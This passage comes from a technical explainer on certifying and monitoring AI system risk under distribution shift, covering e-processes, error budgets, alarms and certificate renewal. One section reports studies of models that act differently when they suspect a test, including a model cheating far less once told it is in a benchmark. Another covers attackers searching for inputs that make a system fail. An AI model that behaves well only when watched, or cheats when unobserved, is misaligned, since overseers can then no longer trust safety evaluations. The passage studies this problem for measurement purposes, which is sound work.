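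Adhikary and colleagues could not identify a particular cause of the failures. The average risk was similar for patients with and without major surgery, and the data did not record the scanner or imaging protocol. They think reweighting the scans might not be enough, because the relationship between images and correct outlines may have changed too. For instance, if doctors at one hospital draw the edge of the duodenum differently, the same scan has a different correct outline there. They instead recalibrated with labelled scans from the new collection, and 25 were enough to give six organs a useful threshold.

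### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently when its input contains signs that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs with such signs and 20% of inputs without them. If 95% of test inputs contain these signs, the measured failure rate is about 2%. If no deployment inputs contain them, the failure rate in deployment is 20%, and running more tests of the same kind will not reveal this.

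If the clue is in the input, this is technically a covariate shift, since the model's behaviour on any exact input has not changed. But weighting won't work if every test contains a clue that real requests lack, because it requires test inputs that also occur in deployment. A tester who records only the topic of each request will see what looks like an outcome shift.

Catching the difference by monitoring the model in use may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that tests before release indicate AI systems are losing several of the properties that make monitoring possible. Suspicion matters for a certificate only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

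*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described there as very tentative, in which models were given a task with an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. If the Fable 5.2 result holds more widely, a tester who reveals the purpose of a test could underestimate the cheating rate by a factor of about five.

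Models can also do worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests at OpenAI with similar situations in real use, all of them long tasks in which an AI agent encountered something like a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the tests, so a certificate based on these tests would have overstated the risk. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

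A fixed safety margin therefore can't correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because the size and direction of the effect depend on the model and on what it infers the test is about. It is safer to draw the tests from real traffic and remove anything that distinguishes them from ordinary requests. The developer still has to check that the model behaves the same in tests as in comparable real situations.

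### Attackers who look for weak inputs

An attacker deliberately causes a covariate shift towards inputs on which the system fails. No fixed ρ limits this shift, since an attacker who finds one reliable failure can send that input repeatedly. Any slice with a risk above zero could then have a risk close to 100% on the attacker's traffic.

Random testing gives little protection against an attacker who can try many inputs. Suppose a slice passes 2,995 random tests without a failure, which certifies a risk of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the true risk is exactly 0.1%, an attacker who also tries 2,995 random inputs has a 95% chance of finding a failure. An attacker with some idea of where the system is weak will need fewer attempts.

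If the developer can limit attacks to a fraction a of the traffic, the overall risk is at most a + (1 − a)R, where R is the risk on ordinary traffic. With a = 0.5% and R = 1%, that is about 1.5%. This may be acceptable for a translation tool, but for an assistant that can make payments, attacks may cause most of the harm even at 0.5% of traffic, so attacked inputs need their own slice and a stricter limit.

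The developer can hire people to attack the system and use the results to certify that slice, but the certificate covers only attacks drawn from the same distribution. Real attackers can change their methods once the old ones stop working. Limiting the number of attempts helps regardless of the method they use. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker whose account is blocked after ten independent attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker with 300 accounts has a 95% chance, so the developer also has to prevent one person from opening many accounts.

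## Monitoring and renewing the guarantees

A certificate describes a system and its inputs at the time of testing, and both can change afterwards. The developer therefore has to keep testing, either to detect that a slice has become unsafe or to renew its certificate. Each new check is another chance to be wrong, so repeated checks need a correction, just as testing many slices does.

If a developer checks a slice every week for a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%, even if nothing changes. Repeated renewals can also certify an unsafe slice. If the slice's risk is just above a 5% limit and the developer runs 59 fresh tests each week, the slice will pass them all in about one week in 20. There is a 92% chance that this happens at least once in the year, and the developer might then keep the certificate from that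 week.

Even if the developer adds each week's tests to the old ones, an ordinary 95% upper bound recomputed after every test is certain to fall below the true risk at some point if testing continues long enough.

### Dividing the error budget over time

The simplest repair is Bonferroni's rule, applied to dates instead of slices. With H planned checks, each gets an error budget of δ/H. If the checks have no end date, the budgets can shrink instead. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, giving check number j a budget of 6δ/(π²j²) keeps the total at δ forever. For a 5% limit and δ = 5%, the number of clean tests per check becomes:

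| Check | Equal budgets for 52 checks | Shrinking budgets, no end date |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 136 | 69 |
| 10th | 136 | 158 |
| 52nd | 136 | 223 |

Every check needs new data, so a year of weekly renewals with equal budgets takes 7,072 tests per slice. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that every certificate issued during the year was true at the time of its tests.

### Bounds that stay valid at every moment

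The other repair lets the tester look at the results as often as they like. It uses an *e-process*, which is an e-value that the tester updates after each result and that remains valid whenever they stop. The earlier bet that a slice's risk is 1%, rather than 5% or more, is an example. The tester's stake starts at 1, rises with each pass and falls with each failure.

By *Ville's inequality*, if the slice is unsafe throughout, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the tester stops as soon as the stake reaches 1/δ, which happens with probability P. The expected stake is then at least P/δ. But the stake of an unsafe slice is not expected to grow beyond its starting value of 1, so P/δ is at most 1 and P is at most δ.

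For δ = 5%, the tester certifies the slice when the stake reaches 20:

| Failures so far | Tests needed, size fixed in advance | Tests needed, e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

With a fixed plan, a tester has to choose one row of the table before starting, but the e-process lets them continue after a failure and move down to a later row.

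Similarly, a *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one after each test, that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester can build one by running an e-process against every possible risk level and reporting the lowest level that the data have ruled out. With the bet above, 100 clean tests give an upper bound of 3.9%, compared with 3.0% for a sample size fixed in advance.

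The weakness of both tools is that they give old evidence as much weight as new evidence. To raise an alarm when risk exceeds 5%, the tester can bet on a risk of 10%, doubling the stake after each failure and multiplying it by 0.90/0.95 after each pass. If the risk is 10% from the start, the stake reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after roughly 160 tests. But if the risk is 1% for the first 1,000 tests and then rises to 10%, the stake has shrunk so much that the alarm takes about 2,400 more tests.

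Restarting the stake at fixed dates solves this. With monthly restarts for a year, each month gets a twelfth of the error budget, so the alarm level rises from 20 to 240. The alarm then comes roughly 280 tests after the restart. *CUSUM*, a standard method for detecting changes, instead resets the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. It reacts quickly whenever a change occurs but will eventually raise a false alarm, so testers choose its threshold to make false alarms rare.

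### Many slices at many times

A developer who monitors J slices at H dates has J × H chances of error. With 20 slices and 52 weekly checks, each check gets an error budget of 5%/1,040, and showing that a slice's failure rate is below 5% requires 194 clean tests per slice per week. With one e-process per slice, the developer corrects only for the number of slices. Each stake has to reach 20/0.05, or 400, which takes 146 clean tests per slice over the whole period. The e-process needs fewer tests because it doesn't establish each slice's safety again every week, as the weekly checks do. If a few wrong certificates are acceptable, e-BH can take the current stakes as its input.

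Evidence about rare slices accumulates slowly. If reviewers label 500 random outputs a week, a slice with 20% of the traffic reaches 146 labels in the second week, while one with 1% takes about 29 weeks. Labelling 25 outputs from each slice every week would shorten the wait to about six weeks, provided the rare slice has enough traffic. Even if every test passes, a long wait means the certificate relies on results from months ago, when the inputs may have been different.

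### Testing an e-process on shifted data

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies e-processes to specialist language models that keep learning after deployment, such as a hospital's question-answering system. A fixed program checks each output, and at most a share α of the released outputs may fail the check. The method runs an e-process for each of 15 confidence thresholds and uses the most lenient threshold it has certified. If it has certified none, the system releases nothing.

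To simulate shifts, the researchers rearranged medical and mathematical questions into 16 difficult orders, with ten runs of each. A run counted as a violation if the failure rate among released outputs broke the limit at any point:

| Method | Runs with a violation | Orders in which the system released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| E-process for each threshold | 0 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
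| Learn-then-Test | 40 of 160 | 10 of 16 |
| Fixed threshold | 136 of 160 | 0 of 16 |

The method refused everything in more than half of these orders, although the abstract describes it as never doing so. It still had an advantage over conformal risk control, which refused just as often and had 36 violations.

In a second experiment, Khosravi and Huo updated the models between rounds of questions. Across five combinations of model and task, they found no violations in 100 runs, and the system released at least half of its outputs at the main risk limits. The proof does not fully cover this result because it assumes that a safe threshold stays safe. It needs this assumption because the standard version of the method never withdraws a certificate. On one task, the most lenient safe threshold appeared to fall three times in eight rounds of updates. Even when the proof applies, it guarantees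 a failure rate of at most α plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more outputs.

A second version withdraws all certificates on fixed dates and starts again, with a smaller error budget each time. Recertifying a threshold takes about 100 to 400 outputs. For models that change quickly, the researchers recommend restarting every 200 to 500 outputs, so the system could spend much of its time without a certificate.

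The program also has to check outputs that the system withholds. If it checks only released outputs, the system can never qualify for a more lenient threshold. Checking a random tenth of all outputs keeps the guarantee but can make certification take up to ten times as long.

### Fresh checks in every period

Another approach is to let each certificate expire quickly. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this to electricity grids. Operators need to know whether losing any single line would overload another. Calculating this exactly for every line takes too long, so they use a quick approximation to decide which lines to skip.

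In each control period, the method draws a random sample of possible line failures and runs the exact calculation on them. It then tests cut-offs for the quick score, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first that fails. Every case above the last cut-off that passed gets the exact calculation. The guarantee depends only on the sample being random, so it holds even if the grid has changed completely since the last period or the quick score is useless. With a bad score, the operator has to run the exact calculation on more cases.

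The main tests used a limit of 15% and δ = 10%. On a model of a large grid after a shift in operating conditions, 67.1% of the cases skipped using a cut-off calibrated on old data were actually overloads. Fresh checks reduced this to 1.1%, but the method ran 47% of the exact calculations. In another test, a new controller made the grid much more stressed. The share of skipped cases that were overloads was 16.6% with the old cut-off and 4.3% with fresh checks, which used 84% of the full computation.

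Each period has its own 10% chance (δ) of a false certificate. To cover 24 hourly periods together, Manoharan would divide δ by 24, which raises the minimum sample from 15 clean cases to 34. If a period has too few cases, the method calculates them all with a trusted program. This is possible because the program can label any case in milliseconds, so a company that needs doctors to review its chatbot's answers could not do the same.

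### An alarm is not a bound on risk

Many monitors track the model's inputs or answers because this requires no labels. In Li's security-agent study, for example, a classifier applied to traffic from another network returned empty prediction sets for 96% to 100% of inputs. Such a signal shows that something has changed, but the change may be harmless. Monitors of this kind may also miss a dangerous change.

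In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on language models that choose from a list of options, for instance to route a customer's message. Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 that were partly or wholly shifted. When all the later items came from a new subject area, a monitor that measured how unusual the inputs were raised an alarm in 97% to 98% of streams, after about 12 items.

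The same monitor almost never detected a change in how common each answer was. A test that compared the frequencies of the model's answers with past frequencies detected this change in 95% to 99% of streams, after about 36 items, but it also raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams, above its 5% target. The shift did little harm. The smaller of the two main models was more accurate on the shifted items than on its ordinary data, because the shifted items came from an easy task.

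The system answers only if its estimated risk of error is below a threshold. Saeed and colleagues certified one threshold on ordinary data and another on two datasets chosen to represent a shift. The system uses the stricter threshold for inputs unlike its known data and for all inputs after an alarm.

This switch usually worked better than a single threshold but did not restore the 10% limit. On a broad knowledge test, the share of streams above the limit fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. When requests often matched none of the options, the smaller model answered fewer of them after the switch, but its answers were no safer, and the share of streams above the limit rose from 20% to 38%.

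The researchers also tried using the stricter threshold for every input, with or without an alarm. The number of tests above the limit fell from 4 to 3 of 27 for the smaller model and from 6 to 2 for the larger one. The larger model then answered 53% of shifted inputs instead of 60%. The researchers found this rule after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation. Neither rule has a guarantee for a new kind of shift.

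New labels did not reliably solve the problem either. After adapting the models to new tasks, the researchers certified thresholds again with 160 labelled examples per task. The smaller model then had an error rate of 11.6% on its original tasks, above the limit. On one new task, it answered about five of 400 questions and got two wrong.

### Shifts that the system causes

A developer who knows how a shift will arise can limit it in advance, as when the system causes the shift by choosing different actions after an update. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an old policy known to be safe and a new one that performs better but is untested. The method caps the new policy's probability of each action at β times the old policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

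For example, suppose action A fails 2% of the time and action B fails 20% of the time. The old policy chooses B 10% of the time and fails 3.8% of the time. The new policy chooses B 70% of the time and fails 14.6% of the time. With β = 1.5, the cap on B's probability is 15%, while A keeps its new probability of 30%. After rescaling, the system chooses A two thirds of the time and B one third, and the risk of failure is 8%.

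In practice, the developer does not know the failure rates. The method estimates the risk at each β by reweighting results from earlier policies, as in the correction for covariate shift, and adds an allowance for the worst possible loss. It raises β until the estimate reaches the limit. The system can compute the weights from the known probability that each policy would choose each action, so it does not have to estimate them from the inputs.

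In one experiment, a model proposed sequences for a simulated molecular design task in which many sequences are infeasible. Without the cap, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. The cap kept it near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% also produced slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts.

Prinster and colleagues bound only the average risk over possible calibration data, and their bound includes a term that grows if the choice of β is sensitive to single examples. Their experiments also used approximate weights. The method assumes that the situations the system faces stay the same, so the developer still has to monitor external shifts.

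### Harm before the alarm

Even a good monitor can't detect a rise in risk until some failures have occurred. Suppose a slice receives 10,000 requests a day, reviewers label 100 of them at random, and the risk of failure rises from 5% to 10%. An e-process that starts when the risk rises needs roughly 160 labels, or 1.6 days, to raise an alarm. By then the system has handled 16,000 requests and failed on about 1,600, which is 800 more than a 5% limit allows. If each label takes 30 days to arrive, as with some medical outcomes, another 15,000 excess failures will occur before the alarm.

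Smaller changes take much longer to detect. In experiments by Priye and colleagues, monitoring detected, within 2,000 probes, only 11.3% of the outcome shifts that affected 2.5% of cases. The number of failures before an alarm depends on traffic as well as on the number of labels, so the developer can reduce the harm by releasing each new version to a small share of users first.

A larger error budget for alarms also shortens the delay. It can be larger than the budget for certificates because losing some service to a false alarm is less serious than the safety risk from a false certificate. Allowing a 20% chance of a false alarm lowers the alarm level from 20 to 5 and the delay from roughly 160 labels to roughly 95.

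Missing labels can hide a problem because the cases users complain about, or that reviewers find easy to judge, are not a random sample. A cautious tester counts every sampled case without a label as a failure. If 10 of 200 labels are missing and the other 190 cases pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 8%, too high for a 5% certificate.

### Rules for renewal and suspension

It is safer for certificates to expire on a fixed date unless new tests support them. The absence of an alarm is not enough to renew a certificate, because a monitor with too few labels also raises no alarm. The developer should write the renewal rule before seeing any of the new results, or the choices in it become another form of selection.

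The rule first has to list the slices, specify which of them the developer may merge if data are scarce, and fix the sample sizes and the error budget. Suppose a developer has ten slices with a limit of 5% each and renews them all every quarter for three years. That makes 120 certificates. For all of them to be true together with 95% confidence, each gets an error budget of 0.042%.

At that budget, a slice can pass with up to four failures in 313 tests, so each quarter takes 3,130 labels. A slice with a true risk of 1% passes 79% of the time, so about two safe slices in ten will fail each renewal. The developer can start testing early enough for a second attempt, but that attempt needs new data and its own share of the error budget. A regulator who cares only about the current set of certificates could accept an error budget of 5% per quarter, which takes fewer tests but allows an average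 of up to 0.6 quarters with a false certificate over the three years.

The rule should also list the events that end a certificate early. A new version of the model is one, since the old tests were run on a different system. An alarm in one slice might suspend only that slice's certificate, but if the likely cause is a change to the whole system, the other certificates are in doubt too.

During a suspension, the system can refuse requests in the slice, pass them to people or return to an earlier version that still has a valid certificate. If it keeps answering without a valid certificate, the bound on overall risk must count every request in the slice as a failure. For a slice with 4% of the traffic, that adds four percentage points to the bound, compared with 0.2 under a certificate that limits the failure rate to 5%. Refusing requests can also change the other slices, because some users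 will rephrase their question until the system accepts it.

The developer still needs evidence to lift the suspension, and can gather it by having the system keep producing answers that reviewers label but users never see. If the developer has repaired the system, only tests from after the repair count. If nothing has changed, the results that caused the alarm still count against the slice, and the developer can't discard them and retest until the slice passes.
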